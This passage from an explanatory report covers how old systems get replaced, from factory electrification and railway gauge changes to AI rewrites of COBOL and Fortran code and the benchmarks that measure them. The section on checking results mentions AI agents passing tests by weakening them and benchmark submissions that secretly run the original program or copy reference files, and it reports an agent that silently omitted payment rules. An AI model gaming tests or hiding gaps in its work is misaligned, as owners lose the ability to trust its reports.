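| 1889 | 0.015 | 0.3% | no figure |
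| 1899 | 0.48 | 5% | 37% |
| 1909 | 4.6 | 25% | 36% |
| 1919 | 15.6 | 53% | 57% |
| 1929 | 33.8 | 78% | 64% |

Electricity took about 36 years to provide half of the power, and the main economic benefits came later. The economist Paul David made this delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Economists at the time were puzzled that computers had filled offices without obviously raising productivity. David pointed out that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, or electric generators.

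At first, owners mostly replaced the engine and kept everything else. In 1895, a visitor to a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, found electric motors in the basement near the engines they had replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. A chatbot that looks up claims in a 1980s database is a similar arrangement.

Later, engineers gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, and eventually gave each machine its own motor. Owners no longer had to position machines to suit the shafts, so they could arrange them in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and alter one department without stopping the others. But they usually needed a new factory to get all these benefits. David and Wright (1999) argue in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that adoption was slow before the 1920s largely because the old factories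 still worked, so replacing them wasn't profitable.

Cheap electricity also came late. Prices fell substantially in real terms only after about 1914–17, when utilities were largely free of regulation by individual towns and were building regional networks. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), which covers North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, links delays in adoption to transmission lines and financial markets.

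When factories finally reorganised, the gains were large. For about three decades before that, manufacturing output had grown less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. According to David and Wright, the difference was more than 5% a year in 1919–1929. Electricity was only part of the cause. Mass immigration from Europe had just ended, and real industrial wages were 50–70% higher than a decade earlier, which gave employers another reason to reorganise.

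Old equipment stayed in use even during this boom. Subtracting the motors from Devine's totals leaves 13.8 million horsepower of steam and other non-electric drive in 1919, and 9.3 million in 1929. If owners had scrapped none of the 1919 equipment, new motors alone would still have raised electricity's share from 53% to 71%. Some older plants still used electric motors to turn their line shafts in the 1960s. A fast-growing AI economy could likewise make old systems a small part of the whole long before anyone removed them.

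### Converters in New York and Japan

Thomas Edison's early power stations supplied direct current (DC), which flows in one direction. Each had to be within about a mile of its customers, according to American Scientist's *Edison's Final Revenge*. Alternating current (AC), which reverses direction many times a second, could travel much further because engineers could easily raise its voltage to send it and lower it again at the other end. But by the time AC was proven, city centres were already full of DC motors and wiring.

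Utilities solved this problem in the 1890s by adopting the rotary converter, a spinning machine that turned AC into DC. A utility could close its small neighbourhood stations, bring in AC from a large distant plant, and convert it at a substation for the same customers. In a 1988 article on gateway technologies, Paul David and Julie Ann Bunn credit the converter with helping to end the contest between AC and DC, since a utility could choose AC for its future growth without abandoning its DC customers.

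The converter also made DC easier to keep. Some old lifts in Manhattan ran on DC, and the local utility, Consolidated Edison, continued to supply it until November 2007, 125 years after Edison opened his first station there.

Japan has never moved its power grid to a single frequency. In the 1890s, Tokyo's electricity company bought German generators that ran at 50 cycles per second, and Osaka's bought American ones that ran at 60. The mismatch caused almost no trouble while the two networks were separate, but they grew until they met in the middle of the country. The east still uses 50 and the west 60. Since 1965, converter stations have passed limited amounts of power between them. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 shut down power stations in the east, the west could send only about 1 gigawatt across, far less than the Tokyo region had lost. Japan responded by building more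 converters rather than unifying the grid, which would have meant replacing or adjusting generators and industrial motors across half the country.

A gateway between incompatible systems that works well enough on ordinary days removes most of the pressure to fix the incompatibility, and its limits may only become obvious in an emergency. AI agents that translate between old databases could create the same problem, especially if everyone comes to rely on them and nobody tests them under stress.

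### Two overnight changes

By the early 1880s, most American railways had rails 4 feet 8.5 inches apart, but about 70% of track in the South had rails 5 feet apart. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) describes how railways moved cars between the two. A steam hoist lifted each car so that workers could swap the wheels underneath. This took only a few minutes per car, but it required yards full of spare wheel sets, and the mismatched cars damaged track and could tip over on curves.

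On May 31, 1886, railways across the American South stopped their trains. Over the next 36 hours, crews moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track. The railways chose a gauge of 4 feet 9 inches, which was close enough for standard trains and matched an important neighbouring railway. The share of Southern track that standard trains could use rose from 29% in 1885 to 92% in 1887.

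No railway in the interior would have gained by changing gauge first, since that would have cut it off from its neighbours. But most of the large Southern companies belonged to a cartel that fixed freight prices, with its own staff, inspectors and fines. They could use the cartel to agree on a date for the change. It also kept prices up, so members could expect to earn back what they spent. One railway spent about 1.6 times the yearly cost of its breaks in gauge, so it could hope to recover the money in less than two years.

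Replacing an old system quickly doesn't guarantee that customers benefit. Gross estimates that rail traffic rose by 50% on the shortest route in the sample and steamship traffic fell by 30%. But the cartel's prices did not fall, and there was no measurable effect on total shipments on these routes up to 1890.

The 36 hours cover only the switch itself. Builders had begun choosing different gauges in the 1830s, other regions had converted over the previous decades, and two major lines into the South had switched in 1881 and 1885. The cartel's members decided in July 1885 to convert the following year, but committed to the plan and began preparing only in February 1886, about four months before the switch.

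Sweden's switch from driving on the left to the right has a similar history. It took place early on Sunday, September 3, 1967. The government had banned most traffic overnight. At 4:50 a.m. the remaining vehicles stopped and crossed to the other side of the road, and at 5:00 they drove on. But 83% of voters had rejected the idea in a 1955 referendum. Parliament voted for it in 1963, and officials then spent four years preparing road signs, junctions, buses and a publicity campaign.

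Sweden had to switch from driving on the left to driving on the right all at once, because drivers sharing a road must keep to the same side. The switch was easier because all of Sweden's land neighbours already drove on the right and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left. Buses and trams were harder to adapt because their doors opened on the wrong side, and Stockholm used the occasion to close most of its tram lines.

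### Mobile money in Kenya

In the early 2000s, Kenya had roughly 300,000 landlines for more than 30 million people. By 2007 it had about 11 million mobile subscriptions, and most of their owners had never had a landline. That March, the mobile operator Safaricom launched M-Pesa, a service for sending money by phone. A customer hands cash to an agent, often a shopkeeper, who credits the customer's phone. The customer sends the credit through a text menu, and the recipient collects cash from another agent. Within about four years, most Kenyan households used it.

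Few people had to give up anything to join M-Pesa. Most adults had no bank account, and many workers in the cities had been sending cash home with bus drivers. At the start, recipients could collect money without registering, using a code sent by text message. M-Pesa was therefore useful to the first person in a family who tried it, unlike the new system in the lock-in model, which puts its first users at a disadvantage.

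M-Pesa let customers bypass bank branches, but it still relied on banks. Safaricom holds money equal to its customers' balances in trust accounts at commercial banks, and agents depend on branches for notes and coins. M-Pesa also relied on the state, because the central bank allowed it to launch although Safaricom had no banking licence. Customers registered with national identity cards, and the phone network used radio frequencies licensed by the government, which was also a large shareholder in Safaricom.

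M-Pesa's rapid spread is good evidence that newcomers can grow quickly where an old system never served most people. It is weaker evidence about benefit systems like California's, where even a better phone app can't pay a claimant until someone with authority at the state approves the claim.

### AI companies in the queue for power

AI companies are among the richest and most impatient customers the electricity grid has ever had. AI data centres worldwide had about 30 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity at the end of 2025, roughly what New York State uses at its peak, according to *AI energy use* by the research group Epoch AI. In Epoch AI's overview *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) calculates that American AI data centres could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues. All of American industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025.

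Despite their money, these companies haven't been able to connect to the grid quickly. The *2026 Global Data Centre Outlook* from JLL, a property firm, puts the average wait in the main data-centre markets at over four years. RaboResearch's *The sprint* (2026) gives waits of up to seven years in the US. New power plants also face long waits. Quartz (2026) reported that in the region of PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC, the average time from application to operation rose from under two years in 2008 to over eight in 2025.

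Some of the demand in the queue is probably not real. In Texas, data centres and other large users applied for 198 GW of connections in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to Ascend Analytics' *Can US Interconnection Queues Survive Data Center-Driven Load Growth?*. Texas has never used even half that much power at once. Developers often apply in several places for one project, but grid staff still have to study the applications.

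Rules are partly responsible for the delay in connecting data centres to the grid. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that America has enough electricity for its data centres but has difficulty getting it to them. Utilities size the grid for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so it usually has spare capacity. The article cites an estimate that the grid could free up 76 GW if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, equivalent to about 22 hours of complete shutdown, by partly shutting down at peak times. The technical problems are significant, or data centres would already be doing this, but a connection rule that rewarded flexibility could add more usable capacity than many years of construction.

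### The disturbance of July 2026

At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, a wire on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia pulled out of its fitting, apparently because badly tightened bolts had caused overheating. Automatic switches cut off the fault in about a twentieth of a second, as designed. But nearby data centres detected the disturbance and switched to backup generators, taking 2,970 megawatts (MW) of demand off the grid. With less power flowing, the grid's voltage rose, and about a minute later the high voltage caused another 1,099 MW of demand to disconnect.

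PJM puts the total load transferred at approximately 3,800 MW and calls the event the largest of its kind in its history. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports, using PJM's data, that demand across the region fell by almost 4% within about a minute. Power stations were then producing more electricity than was needed, so operators had to reduce their output. They restored the balance within nine minutes, well inside the 30 that the rules allow. The data centres returned to the grid within half an hour, and the grid suffered no serious damage.

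Similar events in July 2024 and February 2025 had each cut demand by about 1,500 MW. Power Magazine reported that in July 2024 the customers' own equipment, not the utility's, disconnected all of the load because of how it was set. Most of the lasting loss came at the third of six brief voltage dips, and that load did not return for hours. According to NS Energy, NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, explained that planners had prepared for large power stations to fail but not for so many large customers to disconnect at once.

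Apart from the bolts, the equipment mostly worked as designed. A sensitive backup system makes sense for one data centre because it protects expensive machines. But when data centres drawing thousands of megawatts use similar settings, a fault that the grid has already cleared can become a regional disturbance. AI agents that all respond to the same error in an old payment system could have a similar effect, even if each response were reasonable.

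Regulation has moved more slowly than data centre construction. NERC's reliability standards don't yet apply to data centres, although NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* warned about the danger after the 2024 event. On July 16, six days before the latest disturbance, the federal energy regulator ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards by December 31, 2026. These won't set a minimum for "ride-through", the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance. Wharton expects that requirement in 2027, three years after the first large event. Grid operators had already faced the same problem with wind and solar farms, whose electronics also disconnected too readily. PJM and its members approved voluntary guidelines for those farms in 2019.

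### Whether private generation is a bypass

Some companies have stopped waiting and are building power stations beside their data centres. Ostrovsky notes that Elon Musk's company xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre online in only 122 days. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that by July, 59 American sites planned to generate their own power, with a combined capacity of about 90 GW.

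Developers have built much less on-site power for data centres than they have planned. For *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, the research firm Cleanview checked these plans against permits and satellite images. It found that developers had finished four sites in 18 months, totalling 2 GW. It expected the total to reach 3 GW by the end of 2026, a tenth of the capacity that AI data centres worldwide already had a year earlier, and 5 to 13 GW by the end of 2027. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, are more optimistic because they track 75 GW of binding orders in the supply chain for on-site power.

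A company that builds its own gas plant avoids the queue for a grid connection but becomes more dependent on other old systems. It needs a pipeline, an air permit, turbines from a small number of manufacturers, and lenders who believe the plant will run. This year New Mexico's top land official rejected a pipeline that would have supplied a 2.45 GW plant for one of OpenAI's largest planned sites, and Cleanview thinks the site will probably miss its 2027 target. In New Jersey, one of Microsoft's partners has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW gas plant. The partner needs that plant to deliver most of the computing power it promised Microsoft.

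Private plants also lack backup from the grid. When the turbines at a small off-grid data centre in Virginia failed for 24 hours in July, the site ran on diesel generators while smoke from Canadian wildfires was already polluting the air. Neighbours complained of burning lungs, and a local official called for new laws on generators, so a site built off-grid to avoid one regulator may end up facing new rules from another.

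Private power is a temporary measure for several of these projects. Axios reported that xAI's first large data centre started on mobile turbines and now has a grid connection. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has both on-site gas generation and a connection to the state grid, according to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*. The first data centre to pass 1 GW, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, reached that level on grid power in March 2026, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026).

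In 1909, American factories generated the power for nearly two thirds of their electric motor capacity. By 1919, most of that capacity ran on purchased electricity because utilities had become cheaper, although factories' own generation kept growing through the 1920s. Data centres might do the same, with private plants expanding while the grid supplies most of the power, but only if the grid improves. Waits for a connection have recently been getting longer.

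### What separates the fast cases from the slow ones

| Change | How long it took | Who could decide | Link between old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway gauge in the American South | 4 months from firm commitment, 36 hours on the tracks | One cartel | Wheel swaps, slow and costly |
| Driving side in Sweden | 4 years from the vote, one night on the roads | Parliament | None possible |
| Mobile money in Kenya | About 4 years to reach most households | One company, with official consent | Agents who exchanged cash |
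| Electric power in US factories | 36 years to reach half | Each factory owner | Motors on old shafts |
| End of direct current in Manhattan | 125 years from the first station | The local utility | Rotary converters |
| A single frequency in Japan | Unfinished after about 130 years | The state and many utilities | Converter stations |

In both overnight changes, one body could commit everyone to the same date. The cartel had few enough members to meet in one room, and Sweden's parliament could overrule the public. But central authority isn't enough to make a change quick. A single utility ran Manhattan's direct current for decades, and California has never needed anyone else's permission to replace the mainframe.

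The size of the change matters at least as much. Southern railways moved a rail three inches and then ran the same trains to the same stations. Most Swedish drivers kept their cars. Factory owners, by contrast, had to redesign the building and the jobs inside it before they got the full benefit. A benefits agency is more like the factory, because its software, rules and working habits all depend on one another.

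Gateways tend to speed up the arrival of a new system and slow down the disappearance of the old one, which is roughly what the building-on view predicts for AI. The rotary converter helped AC to spread, and Kenya's cash agents made M-Pesa useful from the first day. But good gateways also let direct current survive in New York and two frequencies survive in Japan. The Southern railways, by contrast, had such a bad gateway that they paid to get rid of it.

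Newcomers also spread faster when they don't need the old system's owners to cooperate. M-Pesa could sign up people the banks had ignored. Data centres need the owners of either the grid or the gas network to cooperate, and they have had to wait for both.

### Which conditions advanced AI would alter

AI's largest effect may be on the cost of building the replacement. Suppose an old system costs $100 million a year to run. A new one would cost $500 million to build and $60 million a year to run, and would last ten years. Ignoring interest, the new system would cost a total of $110 million a year, so a sensible owner keeps the old one. If AI cut the building cost to $200 million, the total would fall to $80 million a year and the owner should switch. Owners of working factories kept their steam engines because of the same calculation, and cheap AI labour could reverse it for many software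 systems.

AI could also shorten the preparation. Sweden spent much of its four years of preparation listing what had to change, redesigning it and telling people about it. AI agents could do a lot of that work in parallel and test the result in simulation before the switch. An office that works mainly through software can rearrange its work without a new building, so the factory comparison probably exaggerates the delay for offices. The comparison fits power plants and hospitals much better, at least until robots can do the construction.

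The gauge change suggests legal and pricing problems with having AI agents negotiate binding deals for many owners to switch together. The cartel's members invested partly because they could keep the savings, and Congress outlawed such cartels four years later. AI agents that coordinated a whole industry's switch might violate the same laws, or leave customers paying the old prices for the new system.

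AI doesn't automatically gain the authority to set a date for replacing an old system. Governments might grant that authority in an emergency, or once they trust AI enough, but Swedish officials needed a vote in parliament even to change which side of the road people drove on. New Mexico's land official could stop a pipeline for one of the richest technology projects in the world. A more capable AI might have found another route for the pipeline, or a better argument for the proposed one, but someone would still have had to approve it.

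### The limits of hand-picked cases

Historians remember the Southern railways and Sweden because those changes were unusually fast, and David chose the dynamo to explain a delay. Nobody knows how common such fast or delayed changes are, because failed replacements leave fewer records and smooth ones attract little research. The conditions in the table fit these six cases partly because they were drawn from the same cases.

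The choice of dates can also make a case look fast or slow. The gauge change took half a century if counted from the first incompatible tracks. Electrification took two decades if counted only over the years when American factories moved from 25% to 78% electric power. Forecasters who expect rapid change tend to count from the start of the decisive push, while sceptics tend to count from the invention.

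A fairer test would start with a fixed list of old systems and track what happened to all of them. GAO's 2019 list of ten systems is a small example, because auditors named them before anyone knew which agencies would succeed. Rechecking that list over the next few years would show more about AI's effect than another example from railway history.

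## Whether AI can rewrite old software faithfully

A cheap replacement for an old system is useful only if it does what the old one did. AI can already write the new code for a few cents per line, but checking that the code behaves like the original is harder.

### What a rewrite has to preserve

The people who built an old program may have left, and its documentation may be lost, as Miranda (2026) notes in *ChatGPT ya programa en COBOL*. The code is then the only full record of what the program must do, and small details of the old language are part of that record.

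Suppose a COBOL program halves a payment of $1.15. COBOL normally stores money in decimal, so the result is exactly 57.5 cents, which becomes 58 if the program is instructed to round. Many newer languages store fractions in binary unless the programmer chooses otherwise, and 1.15 has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The computer stores a number slightly below 1.15, so half of it is slightly below 57.5 cents and rounds to 57.

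A careful translator can avoid this by using a decimal type, which Java and Python both provide. But the translator must also check whether the original code uses ROUNDED. Without it, COBOL drops the extra digit, and the faithful answer is 57. Few claimants would care about a one-cent difference, but it might stop an accounting program that expects its totals to match the payments program's.

Other programs can also depend on behavior of the old program that nobody intended. IBM mainframes traditionally use a character code that sorts letters before digits, while most other computers sort digits first. A translated program could therefore output the right records in a different order, and the next program in the nightly run might rely on the original order.

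In Fortran 77, a scientific language from the 1970s, a misspelled variable name silently creates a new variable instead of causing an error, according to Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents*. A translator who corrects the spelling changes the results, and engineers may have spent decades adjusting other numbers to compensate for the mistake.

AI companies now test their models on such details. One task in Factory's *Legacy Bench* can involve decoding amounts of money from a compressed decimal format and writing them out with every field in the right column. Another involves a telephone billing program that corrupts records because it reads bytes in the wrong order.

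### Seventy per cent on average, but rarely everything

Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) measures how well AI models can reproduce a working program in another language. Each model receives the original program and instructions, works without internet access, and submits a new version. The grader then runs hidden tests on that version. A separate checker gives zero to any submission that secretly runs the original program, copies reference files or contains memorised answers.

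Most of the benchmark is 30 open-source command-line programs, which people operate by typing instructions. Each is written in Python, Java, Kotlin, Rust or C++, and the model has to rewrite it in the other four, which makes 120 migrations with roughly 100 to 400 tests each. The rest is ten COBOL systems that the model has to move to Java. Some are open source and Vals AI built the others, with features such as overnight batch jobs and terminal screens.

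The overall score is the average share of tests passed, with the command-line programs counting three times as much as the COBOL systems. On October 29, 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was first with 69.8%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 68.2% and GPT-6 Astra with 67.7%.

Complete success was much rarer. In Vals AI's analysis of the 120 command-line migrations, only Claude Fable 5 passed every test on any migration, and it did so on 6. GPT-6 Astra, which the analysis names as the leader, passed at least half the tests on 89 migrations and at least 65% on 78, but never passed all of them. Two models now rank ahead of Astra, so Vals AI may have written the analysis before testing them.

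The average score shows roughly how much of the old behaviour the AI has reproduced. The number of perfect migrations is more useful to an owner deciding whether to switch the old program off. The average can be high even when few migrations are perfect, because a small chance of failing each test adds up over many tests. If the new version of a program has an independent 99% chance of passing each of 200 tests, it has only a 13% chance of passing them all. At 99.9% per test, that chance rises to 82%.

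Real failures are not independent. One misread date format might fail 50 tests, and one correction would then fix them all. A rewrite that scores 70% could therefore need only an afternoon of repairs, or it could reflect a basic misunderstanding of the program. Some owners may not need a perfect score. A failed test might only check the wording of an error message, although another program might search for that exact wording.

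The choice of new language made little difference, with average pass rates across all 79 models ranging from 21.9% for Rust to 23.1% for Java. This suggests that the main difficulty is working out everything the old program does rather than writing in the new language.

The COBOL scores, calculated from the published overall and command-line scores, look quite different. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the calculation is (69.83 − 0.75 × 69.8) ÷ 0.25, or about 70%. About two dozen models score almost exactly 70%, and no model scores higher. One of the models at 70%, Mistral Large 4 Preview, averages only 17% on the command-line programs.

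The models probably all passed every test on seven COBOL systems and none on the other three, perhaps because of a fault in the tests, since models of such different ability are unlikely to fail the same share of tests by chance. If so, many models, including cheap ones, can already translate small COBOL systems perfectly, and the 70% means something completely different from the 70% for command-line programs.

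Vals AI has since replaced this version of the benchmark with version 1.1, which has revised tests and runs the models in different agent software, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

An owner could easily afford to have several models attempt the same migration and compare their answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost about $46 per test and took over three hours, but GPT-6.1 Sol scored 65% for $6.51, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 46% for under a dollar. Comparing answers would not reveal an error that all the models made.

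### OpenAI's COBOL and Fortran results

OpenAI has reported higher success rates on its own tests. *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*, which it published on October 19, 2026, describes two of them. COBOL and Fortran count as "low-resource" because models have less code and documentation to learn from than they do for Python.

In the first test, a model has to build a database engine from scratch in each of 20 languages, compatible with the widely used SQLite. According to Miranda, GPT-6 Astra averaged 87.4%, compared with 26.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The score rose from 10.9% to 72.1% in COBOL and from 21.4% to 83.5% in Fortran. These results show that models are quickly getting better at writing old languages, but the test doesn't measure whether they can preserve an old program's behaviour, because it doesn't include an old program to rewrite.

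OpenAI tested whether GPT-6.1 Sol could faithfully rewrite existing COBOL applications in C++, Java, Kotlin, Python or Rust. OpenAI counted a migration as successful only if the output matched the original byte for byte on every hidden test. The model succeeded 86.6% of the time with little reasoning and 97.9% with more.

OpenAI designed this test and trained its models to handle these languages, so the result may overstate their ability. But the standard is demanding, and the result is consistent with the COBOL scores that Vals AI's figures imply. Perfect results may be much rarer on command-line programs because these can have dozens of options that interact, while a typical COBOL job reads one file with a fixed layout and writes another.

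Even if 97.9% of translations were correct in a system of 1,000 separate programs, about 21 would be wrong and need fixing. OpenAI's hidden tests identify the failures, but an agency migrating its own system would need its own tests to find them.

### How an owner can check the result

Many old systems have no tests, or have tests that cover only part of what they do. An AI agent may also pass the tests by weakening them, for example by leaving difficult code untested. *FreshBrew* (2025), a benchmark for moving projects from Java 8 to Java 17, guards against this by requiring the new version to compile and pass all the original tests. The share of code that the tests run may also fall by no more than five percentage points.

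An owner can also create tests by recording what the old system does. California's mainframe processes millions of transactions every night, so engineers could feed the same transactions to a new system and compare the results. This would catch common errors quickly. A type of case that occurs once in a million transactions has a 95% chance of appearing in a replay of 3 million.

Replaying old transactions is a poor test of rules that were not in use when those transactions took place. Extra weeks of unemployment benefit may apply only in a recession, so records from good years would contain no examples. The new system could match the old one perfectly for years and then fail in a recession, when the most people need it.

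Engineers can search for such cases in the code instead. *Automated Testing of COBOL to Java Transformation* describes a testing framework for IBM's translation tool. The framework uses symbolic execution, a method that treats inputs as unknowns and works out which values would send the program down each path. It then generates tests from the results to compare the Java version with the COBOL original. The paper argues that this is necessary because AI-translated code "cannot be trusted to correctly translate the original code". Models have improved a great deal since then, but engineers still need to find the remaining errors.

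AI agents can also miss whole parts of the old program. TechChannel's *Claude Code and COBOL* describes a test on two real programs that calculated payments for Medicare, the US health programme for older people. The tester ran the analysis three times, and each time the agent found no rules in the main payment calculation. Nothing in the agent's output showed that anything was missing.

TechChannel blames the way such agents read code. They choose what to open next based on what they have already seen, so they may not read every part. This is a serious flaw in an unsupervised agent, but ordinary software can fix much of it by listing every part of the program and checking that the agent has dealt with each one. Mistral, a French AI company, used a similar method in a recent migration.

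### Mistral's Fortran migration

A European energy operator had an underground reservoir simulator written in 40,000 lines of Fortran 77. It had no test suite, and its documentation was scattered across old PDFs and code comments. Mistral says it rewrote the simulator in C++, a newer language that allows clearer structure.

Mistral's engineers first built a way to compare the Fortran program with its C++ rewrite. The energy company's engineers chose critical points within the calculation. AI agents added code to the Fortran program to save its values at those points, then checked that each new C++ module produced the same values. If the final answers had differed, the engineers could have seen where the calculations first diverged.

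To document the old code, the team used a conventional program to build a tree showing which routines called which others. More than 100 agents then worked up the tree from the bottom, writing an explanation of each routine. Because the tree came from the code, agents could not miss a routine just by failing to open it.

The translation took three attempts. In the first, agents worked unsupervised for a week, each translating one routine on its own. The resulting program ran, but Mistral says it looked like "Fortran retyped in C++ syntax". It still shared data across the whole program and jumped around as confusingly as the original.

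In the second attempt, separate agents planned, coded, tested and reviewed each module. The code was much better, but agents sometimes got stuck on a bug after trying a few fixes. For the final version, a person ran the process module by module and stepped in when the agents needed help.

Mistral's article describes its own work and is meant to attract customers, but it is still useful because it covers failures as well as success. It also explains why faithful rewriting is harder than translation. A line-by-line translation is easy to compare with the original but keeps its bad design. Restructuring the code makes it easier to maintain, but proving that it behaves the same takes more work because its parts no longer correspond to the old ones.

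### How long the last few per cent take

AI can do much of a migration within a modern language when the results are easy to check. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes how Airbnb moved its test code from one testing tool to another. AI converted 75% of the files in four hours. The engineers then built a more elaborate process to retry the failures, which brought the total to 97% after four days. They finished the remaining 3% in a week, with some help from AI.

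The last 3% of the files took longer than the first 97%. Airbnb reported this in March 2025, and models are much better now. A year later, Asana, which makes project management software, did a similar migration in two weeks, while Airbnb's took six weeks in total. The Pragmatic Engineer finds Asana's two weeks credible but doubts the $6 million cost figure OpenAI quoted in connection with the project.

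Test code is convenient to migrate because engineers can run each file and see at once whether it works, and customers don't lose money if a converted test is wrong. A benefits system has neither advantage, so the slow part of the work is likely to be a larger share of it.

### Keeping the old core and putting AI on top

Replacing a bank's core system, which holds its accounts, can take five years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Hands Banks a Shortcut Around Billion-Dollar Core Rewrites* (2026). Bank employees therefore still read a balance from a decades-old terminal and type it into a modern web form. An AI agent that can use a computer screen could do this without changes to the core.

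Unlike California's macros, such an agent can adjust when the screen changes. PYMNTS reports that GPT-6 Astra finishes a screen task in about half the time its predecessor took. But even the best AI completes fewer than a third of long tasks that resemble real office work, so banks would need people to notice failures and fix them.

Better agents could make this arrangement permanent. Suppose a new core would cost a bank $200 million and save it $40 million a year, including the $30 million it spends on people copying data between systems. The new core would pay for itself in five years. If agents did the copying for $5 million a year, the new core would save only $15 million a year and take more than 13 years to pay for itself.

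AI would also make the new core cheaper. In this example, its cost would have to fall to $75 million to bring the wait back to five years. So whether banks keep their old systems could depend on whether AI agents can reliably operate the old screens before AI can reliably rewrite the software behind them. Agents have an advantage because a bank can start with one task and stop if it goes badly.

IBM argues that better translation will not soon move software off mainframes, because translating code does not replace the platform it runs on. A COBOL program on a mainframe also relies on a database, security settings, a schedule for nightly jobs and software that stops two transactions from changing the same record at once. A perfect Java copy would still need all of these, on the old machine or a new one.

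IBM has an interest in this argument because it sells mainframes and support for them. But it also sells an AI tool that translates COBOL into Java, which can still run on an IBM mainframe. *Enterprise Scale COBOL to Java Translation LLMs Augmented with Program Analysis* describes the tool's method. Conventional software analyses the whole program and plans the new structure, then a language model translates the logic. On 20 sample programs and 10 from customers, the typical score for functional correctness was above 75%. Another language model gave the scores, so they are weaker evidence than a byte-for-byte comparison.

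The objection is sound for now, whoever makes it. It is weaker than it would have been two years ago, because AI agents can also help to move databases, rewrite timetables and test the new platform. But they can't decide on their own how long payments may be unavailable during the switch.

### Proofs instead of tests

Tests check only the cases someone has tried. Even an eight-byte input has about 18 billion billion possible values, so 400 tests cover almost none of them. Formal verification avoids this problem. An engineer states a property mathematically and writes a proof that the program always has it, and a computer checks every step.

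Verification used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the small central part of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked on the project with a partner, Theorem. In some cases, Claude found bugs and patched them before proving the property.

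One of the proofs is about a library for RISC-V, an open chip design. It shows that single-threaded test programs (ones that do one thing at a time) built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, which no number of tests could show.

The proof doesn't cover longer inputs or programs that do several things at once. It also doesn't show that the library gives the right answers. A program that paid every claimant the wrong amount could still have a valid proof of memory safety, because the proof covers only the property someone chose to state.

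For libraries that need better security, proofs may weaken the case for a rewrite like The Great Refactor. If AI can prove that the existing C code has no memory errors, the owner gets much of the same benefit without asking anyone to adopt a new version. Rust's compiler repeats its checks automatically when the code changes, whereas someone would have to redo the proof each time, though AI could do that too.

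Proving that a migration is faithful would mean showing that the old and new programs give the same output for every input, which Anthropic's security proofs don't do. Engineers would need an exact mathematical description of both languages, including the old compiler's quirks, and of the database and everything else the program uses. Those security proofs do make proving equivalence more realistic, because the expert labour required was one of the main reasons hardly anyone tried.

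If the owner also wanted to correct some of the old program's rules, the proof would have to list each intended difference, which might be a good way to make officials approve the changes explicitly.

### Whether AI-written code becomes the next legacy

Under Britain's new definition, an AI-written replacement could count as a legacy system in its first year if nobody can safely change it. The unsupervised version of Mistral's simulator might have met that definition. It worked, but it kept the old design in a new language, and its human maintainers would have been working on code that none of them wrote.

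Passing more tests does not necessarily mean that people will want to maintain the code. In its benchmark, Vals AI had reviewers separately rate the translated programs' readability, documentation, file structure and style. The models that passed the most tests did not always get the highest ratings.

*FrontierCode 2.0*, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them into the software. Maintainers often reject working code, for example because it duplicates something the project already has. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison. By that standard, a project that accepted every AI change without review would take in a lot of code its maintainers don't want.

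Problems can build up when agents have to extend their own earlier work. *Opus 4.6 GPT 5.3 SCBench* reports a test in which models add to a program in stages. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the core tests at 53.8% of the stages, compared with 44.6% for Opus 4.5. GPT-5.3 Codex passed them at 51.6%, compared with 36.6% for GPT-5.2 Codex. But both newer models wrote more verbose code than their predecessors. The score for structural erosion improved slightly for Claude and worsened slightly for GPT.

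All four of those models are now well behind the best, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about current AI. The pattern is a better reason for concern. Developers can easily train a model to pass tests because a computer can mark the results instantly, but the problems caused by a confusing design may appear only years later, when someone needs to change it.

Ugly code may be much less of a problem than it used to be if AI does the maintenance. People call code unmaintainable when it takes them too long to understand, and an AI can read a million lines without getting tired. A later, better model could also clean up the code or rewrite the whole program.

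This reply is convincing for software that nobody needs to understand in detail, if the owner can check the results. It is weaker for systems that determine who gets paid. An official may have to explain to a judge why the program refused a claim, and legislators may want to know what a change in the law would affect. If only an AI can answer these questions, the agency also depends on the company that supplies it.

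If code takes little time to write, organisations may also end up with far more of it. An agency that can connect two systems in an afternoon might have thousands of such connections within a few years, with nobody responsible for deciding which to remove.

However, a well-run AI migration can leave the software's owner knowing more about it than before. The agents on Mistral's project gathered the scattered documentation and placed it beside the code. The energy company can also compare any future version of the simulator with the Fortran original, so its engineers could later let a better model rewrite the C++ and see which numbers changed.

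## How flaws in inherited data reach AI behaviour

An agency that rewrote all its software perfectly would still have its old records. Engineers can test new code by comparing its output with the old program's, but they usually have no correct copy of a benefits database to check the records against.

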